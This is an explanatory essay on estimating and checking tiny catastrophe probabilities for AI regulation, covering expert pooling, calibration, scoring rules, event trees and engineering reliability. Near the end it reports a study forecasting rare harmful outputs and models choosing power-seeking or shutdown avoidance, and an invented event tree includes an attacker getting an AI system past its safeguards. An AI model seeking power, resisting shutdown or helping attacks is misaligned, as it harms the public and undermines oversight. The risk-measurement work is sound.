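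About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and the geometric mean was 1.6%. Low estimates for individual steps pull the risk down this far because high estimates for other steps cannot offset them. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% would not change the product. Bates concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world.

The arithmetic mean of the same simulations was about 9.6%, so whether the risk exceeds a 3% limit would again depend on which of the two rules is used. About one world in 20 had a risk of 50% or more. Bates acknowledges that a pessimist could draw the opposite lesson from the result, since anyone who learns that we are not in a low-risk world should become much more worried. His figures imply that the average risk in the more dangerous half of worlds is between about 16% and 20%.

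The pessimist's reading is more useful for setting a limit, because the average risk across possible worlds is the probability that a catastrophe happens. If one accepts the simulation, 9.6% is therefore the number to compare with the limit. In the puzzle about aliens, the average can mislead. If a coin flip decided whether there would be ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but seeing none would be no surprise.

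But the simulation assumes that the answers to the six steps are unrelated, which Bates lists among its main weaknesses. Suppose one respondent gives 20% to every step and another gives 95%. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of 0.006% and 74%, with a mean of 37%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the mean falls to 3.6%, because most simulated worlds combine low answers from one person with high answers from the other. When Bates later calculated each respondent's total separately, the geometric mean rose only to 2.3%, but the arithmetic mean rose to 17.3%. His survey is therefore much stronger evidence that the spread matters than it is for any particular number.

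He advises finding out whether we are in a safe world or a dangerous one. In his results, one of the questions that best separated the two was whether an AI seeking power could go on to disempower humanity. Evidence on that step would help a regulator more than another survey about the overall risk.

### Whether a group's median is steady enough

The spread in real surveys is even wider than in the five-expert example. Among the XPT's superforecasters, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. The AI experts' estimates for 2030 spanned roughly ten orders of magnitude.

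A median can be fairly steady even when individual estimates differ this much. The 29 AI experts gave a median of 3% for 2100, and the upper quartile of their answers was 48 times the lower. If they were a random sample from a larger pool whose opinions are roughly log-normal, the median would have an error factor of about 3, giving a 90% range from 1% to 9%. That range is narrow enough to show that the pool's median is above a limit of 0.1%, but not whether it is above or below 5%. Reducing the error factor to 2 would take about 73 such experts.

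This calculation accounts only for chance in which experts from the pool took part. Choosing a different pool can move the median further. Among 59 people at a 2023 summit for those working on existential risk, the median estimate of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 25%. The choice of pool matters even more over short periods. The experts' median for extinction from AI was 8 times the superforecasters' for 2100, but 36 times for 2050 and 200 times for 2030. The choice of panel could therefore strongly affect whether a system due for release next year is approved.

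Forecasters' past accuracy is not enough to decide whose estimates to use. In the XPT, FRI found no meaningful relationship between experts' accuracy on short-run questions and their forecasts of long-run risk. A larger panel drawn from one community would give a steadier median, but that median might only measure the community's opinion more precisely.

### What to report

The panel should publish every estimate, without names if necessary, and say how it treated zeros. It should choose its main pooling rule before it sees the estimates, because choosing afterwards would let it pick the verdict. The arithmetic mean is the natural choice if the limit comes from weighing benefits against expected losses. The panel should also report whether the verdict changes under the median or the geometric mean of odds, or if one expert's estimate is removed.

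For the five experts, the report would show a mean of 2.2%, which is above the 1% limit, and a median and geometric mean of odds that are both about 0.1%. It would also show that the mean falls to 0.28% without the expert who answered 10%. The regulator would then know that her decision depends on one person's answer, and could ask that person to explain it.

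## Checking calibration where events almost never happen

A regulator who receives a pooled estimate of 0.1% will want to know whether events the panel rates at 0.1% happen about once in 1,000 times. A few dozen settled questions are enough to reveal a large error in forecasts of 30%, but checking forecasts of 0.1% takes thousands.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a panel gives a very low probability to each of n independent events, and none of them happens. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99ⁿ. The regulator needs that chance to be below 5% to reject a true rate of 1% at the 95% level, which takes at least 299 questions without an event. For other low rates, the number needed is about 3 divided by the rate, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

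A good panel can easily fail this test. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is a one in four chance that at least one of the 299 events happens. Allowing up to two events makes the test fairer but raises the number of questions to about 630. A panel then has a 5% chance of passing if the true rate is 1%, and a 3% chance of failing if it is 0.1%.

| True rate | Questions without an event needed to reject it | Questions needed to tell it from a rate ten times lower |
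|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 63,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6.3 million |

The last column gives the number of questions needed to demonstrate a resolution of ten. A resolution of two takes many more, about 17,000 to tell 0.1% from 0.2%.

It can take far fewer forecasts to show that a forecaster is badly wrong than to confirm a very small probability. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 299 independent events a 1% chance and another gives each a 1 in a million chance. If none happens, the regulator can reject the first forecaster's figure, but she can't confirm the second's, because this result would also be quite likely if the true rate were 1 in 1,000. If even one happens, she should doubt the second forecaster, whose figures implied only a 0.03% chance of that.

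These numbers assume that the questions are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose the 299 questions come in groups of ten, and each group depends on a single thing, such as whether a particular war breaks out. The ten events in a group then either all happen or all don't. The regulator has the equivalent of about 30 independent questions, and with a true rate of 1% there is a 74% chance that she sees no events. She would need about 2,990 questions to get back to the 95% level. Weaker links raise the number by less. More forecasters don't help, because they are all predicting the same events. The Good Judgment Project's 888,328 forecasts covered only 380 questions.

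Even in an enormous data set, whether small probabilities look too high or too low can depend on what one counts as a single observation. On Polymarket, an online prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 5 cents corresponds to a probability of about 5%. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used 588 million trades to study whether cheap contracts there are overpriced, as bets on outsiders often are at racetracks. Purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% on average when every contract had equal weight. They gained 4.1% when the researchers grouped related contracts, such as those on the different candidates in an election, and weighted each group equally. Weighted by the money spent, the purchases lost 19%, but the 95% confidence interval included zero.

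### Scoring rules near zero

Tournaments usually grade forecasters with a scoring rule instead of counting events at each probability. The Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, barely penalizes errors when probabilities are near zero. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is worse than the best possible by (f − p)².

*The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2018) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 10%. On average, a forecast of 0 scores 0.01 worse than the best possible forecast, and a forecast of 25% scores 0.0225 worse, so the forecaster who calls the event impossible gets the better score. In general, a forecast of 0 beats any forecast that is more than twice the true probability. For example, it beats a forecast of 1 in 400 when the true probability is 1 in 1,000.

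Jewson thinks meteorologists should stop using the Brier score for this reason and instead score forecasts by the probability assigned to what happened, which amounts to using the log score. His case is especially strong for thresholds. If the limit is 1% and the true risk is 10%, a regulator who believes the forecast of 0 will approve the risk, while one who believes the forecast of 25% will correctly refuse it.

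Karger and colleagues also recommend the log score in their 2022 report on existential risk. If a forecaster calls an event impossible and it then happens, the log score gives an infinite penalty, so the forecaster can't recover as they could under the Brier score.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) infer from the log score's infinite penalty that the score is extremely sensitive to underestimates of rare events and insensitive to overestimates. They conclude that a forecaster with a wide range of possible estimates should report the higher end. But the penalty is infinite only for forecasts of exactly zero.

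Suppose the true probability is 0.1%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, using natural logarithms, a forecast of 1% receives an average penalty of 0.0067 per question relative to the best possible score, and a forecast of 0.01% receives a penalty of 0.0014. The penalty for overestimating tenfold is therefore nearly five times the penalty for underestimating tenfold. A forecaster would have to underestimate by a factor of more than 2,000 to be penalized as much as for a tenfold overestimate. Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing when they add that the rule rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of their uncertainty, which can be far above the median.

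The averages don't show how unevenly the penalties are spread across questions. Forecasters who overestimate are penalized a little every time nothing happens, while those who underestimate are penalized only when an event occurs. Over 100 independent questions with a true probability of 0.1%, there is a 90% chance that no event happens. If none does, a forecaster who always said 0 scores better under either scoring rule than one who correctly said 0.1%. A short record therefore tends to favor forecasters who dismiss rare events.

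Some scholars want to correct for this by penalizing underestimates of extinction risk more heavily than overestimates, since underestimates are more dangerous. Karger and colleagues object that this would confuse forecasters and damage the credibility of their estimates. They prefer proper scoring rules, under which forecasters score best on average by reporting what they believe. A regulator can then add her own margin of safety, and anyone can see how large it is. If the forecasters had already added one, she would not know how large the total margin was.

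### How long it takes to expose a forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic track record could reveal whether a forecaster overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she reports anything below 1% as 1%, even an event with a probability of 1 in a million.

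F is the better forecaster, but her advantage is tiny because the two differ on only one question in 100. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many questions each must answer before there is a 95% chance that F has the better score. They get about a hundred million with the log score and a trillion with the Brier score, and conclude that nobody could detect G's error from her record. These figures are rough, and including the constants they leave out gives about two billion and two trillion.

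The result depends heavily on F and G answering different questions. Some sets of questions are harder than others, and some forecasters get luckier outcomes. Over any ordinary record, these differences are much larger than F's advantage. They disappear if both forecasters answer the same questions. On the 99% of questions where the true probability is at least 1%, F and G give the same forecast and get the same score.

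Narayanan and Kapoor do not calculate this case, but it takes only a few steps. Let ε be G's floor of 1%, and let p be the true probability of an event below the floor. With the log score:

- If the event does not happen, F gains about ε − p on G.
- If the event happens, F loses ln(ε/p) to G.
- Averaged over all questions, including those where they agree, F's gain is about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question.
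- The variance of the gain is also about ε²/4.
- For a 95% chance that F is ahead, the average gain over N questions must be 1.645 standard errors above zero, so N = 1.645² × (ε²/4)/(ε²/4)² = 10.8/ε², or about 108,000.

About 1,080 of these questions have a true probability below 1%, and about five of those events will happen. With so few events, the normal approximation in the last step gives a slightly low number of questions, and the exact number is perhaps a third higher. The same method gives about 81,000 questions for the Brier score, where the average gain is ε³/3 and the variance is about ε⁴/3. This reduces the trillion by a factor of more than ten million, and the Brier score does no worse than the log score.

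The other 107,000 or so questions contribute nothing, so an organiser could leave them out and ask only about unlikely events. A well-funded tournament could manage the remaining questions, which number a little over 1,000, about three times as many as in the Good Judgment Project's data.

The original argument is still partly right after this correction, because the number of unlikely questions needed is 10.8/ε, which grows as the floor ε falls. Exposing a forecaster who never goes below 0.01% would take about 108,000 questions with true probabilities below that. Tournaments rarely ask even a thousand such questions, partly because organisers prefer questions whose answers are in doubt. The XPT had only 172 questions across all subjects and time periods.

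Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is that a good record on one kind of question is not evidence of skill on a very different kind. They imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land on Earth within a year. Her record would not persuade anyone, because forecasting elections is too different from forecasting alien landings. They think the same is true of forecasting human extinction from AI, and they argue that governments should not base policy on such estimates. Testing forecasters on more ordinary questions cannot answer this objection, and testing them on more rare events answers it only if skill at forecasting those events carries over to extinction from AI.

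### The 2025 check of the XPT

The best available evidence on whether skill carries over comes from the 38 XPT questions on which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored participants in 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, FRI's short account of the results, reports the probabilities participants gave to four AI advances that happened. Three were language models' scores on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

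| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Because all four outcomes depended on how quickly the same kind of system improved, the evidence for the experts' judgement about AI may be closer in strength to that from a single question. If the outcomes were independent, the four ratios could be multiplied to give 65, which would be strong evidence.

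The experts' advantage did not extend to other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts did worse. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Over all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

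Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Anyone who gives a very low probability on such questions scores well, whatever their reasoning. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, and it did not beat the trend algorithm.

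The scores also do not help a regulator choose between the two groups' estimates of extinction risk, because participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with any of their risk estimates for 2100. A modest relationship could still exist, since 38 questions measure each person's accuracy only roughly, and this noise would make any correlation look smaller than it is.

More XPT questions will settle in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so if he does, that will again clearly favor the experts. If humanity survives, we will learn almost nothing from the forecasts of catastrophe about which group was right. On the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030, the chance of survival is only 1.0002 times as high as on the experts' median.

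### Finding rare events that can be checked

Polymarket's weather markets cover thousands of unlikely events, since each contract is for one temperature range in one city on one day, and most ranges are unlikely. Qiu and Qiu (2026) examined 21,697 of these contracts in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*. Contracts priced under 10 cents were overpriced by about 0.9 percentage points 48 hours before the day's peak temperature, and the error faded as the peak approached.

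The researchers then tested a strategy of betting against such contracts in July 2026, between 30 and 48 hours before the peak. The contracts paid out 2.2% of the time, and the strategy lost 0.13% before fees, so the prices were about right on average. However, the 11,924 bets came from only 310 combinations of city and day. An average error of 0.9 points also matters little for everyday weather decisions, but it is nine times a limit of 0.1%.

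Calibration figures for forecasts below 2% are hard to find. Both Polymarket studies put everything priced under 10 cents into a single group, and the Metaculus forecasts used to compare pooling rules went no lower than 1%. None of these sources shows whether events given a 0.1% chance happen less often than events given a 1% chance.

Treating a 99% forecast that an event will happen as a 1% forecast that it will not would enlarge the sample, but good calibration at 99% may be weak evidence of good calibration at 1%. Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) suggests why people may judge the two differently. A likely event can fail to happen in many ways, some of which forecasters overlook, whereas an unlikely event often has only one or a few ways to happen.

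Market prices are also imperfect measures of what traders believe. Suppose a contract that runs for a year costs 1 cent, and a trader thinks it is almost worthless. To bet against it, she must tie up 99 cents for a year to gain 1 cent, so she would do better with a savings account. Prices near zero may therefore stay too high even when traders know better. This cannot explain all of the bias, since Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that losses on cheap contracts were no smaller in events where betting against them required less cash. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) notes that researchers have also attributed the bias to a taste for risk, misjudged probabilities and unequal information, and warns against assuming any one cause without evidence from the market concerned.

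Parlays, which are bets that pay only if several separate results all happen, are another source of very small probabilities. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied sports bets on Kalshi, a US exchange. Parlays cost more than the prices of their parts multiplied together, even when those prices were almost perfectly calibrated, and the excess grew with the number of parts. Moshrefi attributes the excess to a markup on parlays, so it may be weak evidence of how people judge combined events.

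But researchers could use the same structure to test forecasters directly. If five unrelated events each have a 20% chance, the probability that all five happen is 0.032%. A forecaster who is not allowed to calculate might answer 1%, which the researcher would immediately know is about 30 times too high.

Researchers can also turn ordinary questions about quantities into questions about rare events. Karger and colleagues propose giving forecasters a probability, such as 0.1%, and asking them for the value that matches it. For example, a forecaster might name a temperature that a city has only a 0.1% chance of exceeding on a given day. If she does this for 3,000 independent quantities, about three should exceed her figures, and 30 would be clear evidence that she underestimates extremes. The quantities can include weather readings, share prices and hospital admission counts.

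Tests like these can show whether a panel can use very small numbers sensibly, and a panel that fails them should not estimate catastrophes to the nearest power of ten. Passing is less informative, because the long records of similar cases that make it possible to ask many such questions also let a diligent forecaster do well by looking up how often extreme values occurred in the past. No such records exist for an AI catastrophe.

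### Worlds with known odds

FRI planned to use simulated worlds in its experiments. Checking calibration in them takes far fewer questions, because researchers can compare each forecast with a known probability. If a forecaster says 0.1% and the true figure is 0.01%, one question is enough to show that that forecast was ten times too high.

With 50 such questions, researchers could measure her error factor fairly well. If her errors were log-normal with no overall bias, and the answers implied an error factor of 10, the 95% confidence interval for that factor would run from about 7 to 17. A regulator could use the result to calculate the undecided range around her limit. Getting the same information from events that happen or don't would take many thousands of questions.

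In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues recommend simulated worlds mainly for training. Forecasters would practise estimating probabilities below 1% and learn to distinguish systems that tend to correct themselves from systems in which a small change can set off a runaway process. For climate risks, they might work with one model in which temperatures stay close to the long-term trend and another in which temperatures rise exponentially. They would then do similar exercises on pandemics and nuclear deterrence, in the hope that what they learned in one field would help them in the next.

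This may not work. The report itself notes that a century of research has found it hard to produce large, repeatable transfers of skill even between tasks that differ only on the surface. A suitable simulation of AI risk is also hard to build. Experts disagree about AI largely because they disagree about how advanced systems will behave, and the programmer has to decide that behaviour before running the simulation. A forecaster who does well has understood the programmer's assumptions, which may be wrong about the real world. A fairer design would use several simulations built by people with opposing views and check whether the same forecasters do well in all of them.

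### Scoring forecasters on predicting one another

For long-run questions, FRI rewarded XPT participants for predicting one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing accurate forecasters into two independent teams and rewarding each person for coming close to the other team's median. Researchers can pay the rewards as soon as both teams have answered.

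The method works only if forecasters expect one another to look for the truth. The paper illustrates this with three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They could all write 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody could gain by changing her answer alone. But if two of them know that the third will always do the careful modelling, and expect that doing the same will lead them to the same answer, their best choice is to do it too.

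Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about matters such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, all of which would be settled by the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for a good Brier score, another could win them for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win them in a lottery that ignored accuracy.

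The reciprocal group beat the lottery group and matched the Brier group on the main measure, which used each person's median forecast. On a second measure, which added forecasts of the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles, it did slightly worse than the Brier group, and the difference was statistically significant. Neither measure tested probabilities below 5%.

For very small probabilities, the method would also need a different reward. The paper suggests prizes based on the squared distance between a forecast and the other team's median, which, like the Brier score, barely penalises errors at this scale. If the other team's median is 0.1%, a forecaster who answers 0 is as close as one who answers 0.2%, and one who answers 1 in a million loses almost nothing. Measuring the distance on a log scale would fix this, although the organiser would have to forbid answers of zero.

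Forecasters may also have reasons to hide their real beliefs. They will score better if they ignore important evidence that the other team lacks, or copy a bias they think the other team has. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams to deal with the first problem. If each of 50 people on a team has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, there is only a 0.5% chance that none of them will. For the second, they rely on forecasters with good records, who should have little reason to suspect one another of bias, but such records hardly exist for tiny probabilities.

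In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scoring a "silver-standard" measure, which they would trust only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias, or helps predict outcomes that can be checked. They also suggest pairing each long-run question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters get some feedback within days.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method works on questions like those about COVID-19, but doubt that it can work for AI extinction. Research brings forecasters closer to the truth about next month's oil price, and so closer to one another. It may not have this effect for AI extinction if there is little evidence to find. Because FRI has published the XPT's medians, forecasters in a future tournament could also predict each other's answers more easily, and win prizes, by adjusting those medians slightly. The panel's estimates would then be close together,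 and a regulator who mistook this narrow spread for a small error factor would approve or refuse systems that belong in the undecided range.

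## Supporting the estimate with event trees and test data

An analyst who doubts that anyone can judge a probability of 0.001% directly can split the catastrophe into steps, ask how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the answers. An event tree is a diagram of these steps that branches at each one into success and failure. Engineers first used event trees on a large scale in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026).

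### Multiplying moderate numbers

Here is an invented event tree for the yearly risk that a group uses an AI system to cause a blackout killing at least 1,000 people.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| A capable group decides to attempt the attack | 20% | 20% |
| It gets the AI system to help despite the safeguards | 30% | 6% |
| It breaks into a grid operator's office network | 20% | 1.2% |
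| It gets from there to the grid's controls | 10% | 0.12% |
| It blacks out a large region | 10% | 0.012% |
| The blackout lasts long enough to kill 1,000 people | 10% | 0.0012% |

The event tree's estimate is about 1 in 83,000, but nobody had to judge a probability below 10% to reach it. Forecasters have track records with probabilities of 10% or more, and some steps, such as break-ins to office networks, have past cases to count.

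Suppose each of the six judgements has an error factor of 2. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. For log-normal errors, the error factor K of the product follows from the error factors k₁ to k₆ of the steps:

ln K = √((ln k₁)² + … + (ln k₆)²) = √6 × ln 2 ≈ 1.70, so K ≈ 5.5

The 90% range runs from about 1 in 460,000 to 1 in 15,000. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the regulator can approve the system. If a panel estimated the final number directly, its estimate might have an error factor of 100, which would leave the regulator undecided.

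Adding steps to an event tree does not always improve the estimate. If ten steps each have an independent error factor of 2, their product has an error factor of 9. Splitting a step in two improves the estimate only if experts can judge each part to within a factor of about 1.6, because two independent errors of that size combine to a factor of 2.

### Shared errors and missing paths

The same experts usually judge every step, so if they overrate the AI system, they will probably do so at every step where it helps the attacker, and the errors will not cancel. A correlation of 0.5 is enough to leave the regulator unable to decide, because it raises the error factor of the product from 5.5 to 24. With perfect correlation the factor is 2⁶, or 64, and the range runs from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 1,300.

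Success at one step can also be correlated with success at the others. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of six steps 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, and multiplying six of these rates gives 1.6%. But the true probability that a random attacker completes all six steps is 27%, because nearly everyone who reaches the later steps is skilled. Experts avoid this mistake if they estimate the probability of each step given success at the earlier ones, but they can easily give the average rate instead.

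A tree also covers only the paths that somebody thought of. If attackers could cause the same blackout through a company that supplies the grid's software, and the probability of that is 0.02%, the true total is nearly 18 times the calculated one. The error factors on the six steps don't account for this. Leaving out a path always makes the estimate too low, whereas misjudging a step can make it too high or too low.

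Jackson and colleagues consider this a main reason the classical methods fit AI poorly. Those methods assume that analysts can list the ways a system might fail, which is realistic for a reactor but much less so for a general-purpose AI system. Building a tree can still reveal neglected paths to failure. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post by the research organisation SaferAI, the 1975 study found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the spectacular failures regulators had concentrated on. Four years later, such events led to the Three Mile Island accident.

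### How nuclear and aviation engineers support their numbers

Nuclear engineers combine event trees with fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. Many of the inputs come from records, because pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. Redundancy makes the probability that all the backups fail together much smaller than the failure rate of each one. If a backup generator fails to start 1 time in 100, two independent generators both fail 1 time in 10,000, and three all fail 1 time in a million.

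These small probabilities depend on the failures being independent, as in the blackout example. Suppose 5% of generator failures have a cause that disables every generator at once, such as a flood. Two generators then both fail about 1 time in 1,700, and adding a third only lowers the chance that all fail to about 1 in 2,000. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out the backup generators of several reactors.

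Nuclear engineers can also compare some of their results with experience. The US benchmark for damage to a reactor's core is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The world's power reactors have run for around 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate we would expect about two damaged cores. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five. That sample is small, but it is enough to rule out a worldwide rate of one in a million per reactor-year.

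Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour is far too low to check this way on a new aircraft. For hardware, engineers can use redundancy to support an estimate that low. Suppose three flight computers vote on each output, so that the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If each is wrong once in a million outputs and they fail independently, two or more will be wrong together about 3 times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider it reasonable to assume that physical faults are independent, since engineers can shield each computer, house it separately and give it its own power supply.

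Engineers cannot assume the same for software, because three copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Having separate teams write the versions only partly solves this. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs and failed on 0.07% of them on average. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

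Butler and Finelli show that testing cannot confirm very low failure rates either. A program that fails once in a billion hours runs for about 114,000 years, on average, before its first failure. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 114 years, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. Testers also cannot safely test the versions of a program separately and multiply their failure rates, because the versions may not fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would estimate the joint failure rate at about one in 10 billion hours, which is a thousand times too low.

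Extrapolating from the bugs already found does not save much time. One program that Butler and Finelli discuss failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was fixed and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet a typical requirement for flight control, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini offered a rule of thumb for software about which we know little beyond its record: if it has run for some number of hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for the same number again without failing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". Aviation regulators therefore require strict development procedures for software, with more checking for more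 critical functions, instead of a measured failure rate. Part of aviation's one-in-a-billion figure thus depends on trust in the development process.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

When a number rests on argument because nobody can test it, the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability applies only if the analysis is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the analysis is sound, then

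P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, the analysis has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is flawed. The possibility of a flaw contributes one in a million, so the total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Better component data would not change this, because the total cannot fall below the contribution from a possible flaw.

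A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though the calculations are simple and lives depend on them. The physics can also be incomplete. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

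Particle colliders are their main example. In 1999, physicists calculated that one American collider had a chance of less than 2 in a billion per year of creating a kind of matter that would destroy the Earth. The calculation had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. Two other researchers noticed a gap in the argument only after the collider had been running for five years. It relied on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected limit was even lower, at one in a trillion.

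Some physicists have given probabilities smaller than any analysis could support, because the chance of an algebra mistake in the analysis is far larger. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who had studied whether the Large Hadron Collider might create dangerous black holes, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

When an estimate is as low as one in a billion, doubt about the analysis pushes the total up, because almost any other value is higher. An estimate of 30% is different, because an unknown flaw could just as easily have made it too high. Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to itself. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and one should take the one in a billion at face value, the overall estimate would still be about one in ten million.

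The hardest number to choose is the risk if the analysis is flawed. A regulator who discards an analysis falls back on what she would have believed without it. Suppose a panel puts the risk from an AI system at 0.4%, and an event tree then gives one in a million. If she sees a 5% chance that the tree is badly wrong, and would return to the panel's figure in that case, her estimate should be about 0.02%. This is a twentieth of the panel's figure but still 200 times the tree's. Her estimate therefore still depends on the panel's judgement of the total risk, even though she has modelled the steps.

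A second analysis lowers the floor if it would still hold when the first is wrong. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider is built this way. Any black holes the collider produced would be harmless if they evaporate, as theory predicts. If they do not, an argument about their electric charge applies, and if that fails too, the survival of dense stars under bombardment by cosmic rays limits the danger. If two independent analyses each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if a tenth of the flaws in the first also affect the second, that chance rises to about one in 10,000. Two event trees for AI risk that rely on the same experts could easily have that many flaws in common.

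### Testing the AI system

Some steps in an event tree for AI concern the system's own behaviour, which developers can test. In the simplest test, they send the system many queries and count the bad answers. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failures, developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That bound still allows about 1,000 bad answers if the public sends a million similar queries.

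Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to learn more from a small test. A model's answers vary at random, so a query that it usually refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. The researchers measure the probability of a harmful answer for each test query and examine how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

The method expresses the highest probability among a set of queries as 10 to the power −x, and assumes that x shrinks by the same fraction each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 0.001% (x = 5) and the worst of 1,000 has 0.01% (x = 4), each tenfold increase multiplies x by 0.8. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have x = 3.2, or about 0.06%, and the worst of 100,000 should have x = 2.56, or about 0.3%. In practice, the researchers fit the trend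 to the ten highest values in the test.

They tried this on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four versions of Anthropic's Claude models. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the misuse forecasts were that accurate 86% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries.

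But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of more than 3,000. By the definition used for thresholds, which requires a 90% range, the method's error factor was therefore well above 10. Jones and colleagues do not give uncertainty ranges for individual forecasts, so a developer would not know which ones to distrust.

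Most of these were probabilities that a model would write one exact harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling any answers. A smaller experiment sampled answers and searched them for a revealing keyword. Its average error was only a factor of 1.5, but the probabilities were apparently much larger, which leaves less room for huge errors. The researchers also forecast how often different instructions from a business customer would lead a model to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 5 percentage points, but the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may act differently without a list of options.

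The study's deployments had up to 1,000 times as many queries as its tests, but real systems handle billions of queries a day. The study also drew its test and deployment queries from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, so the queries after release may be worse than anything in the test.

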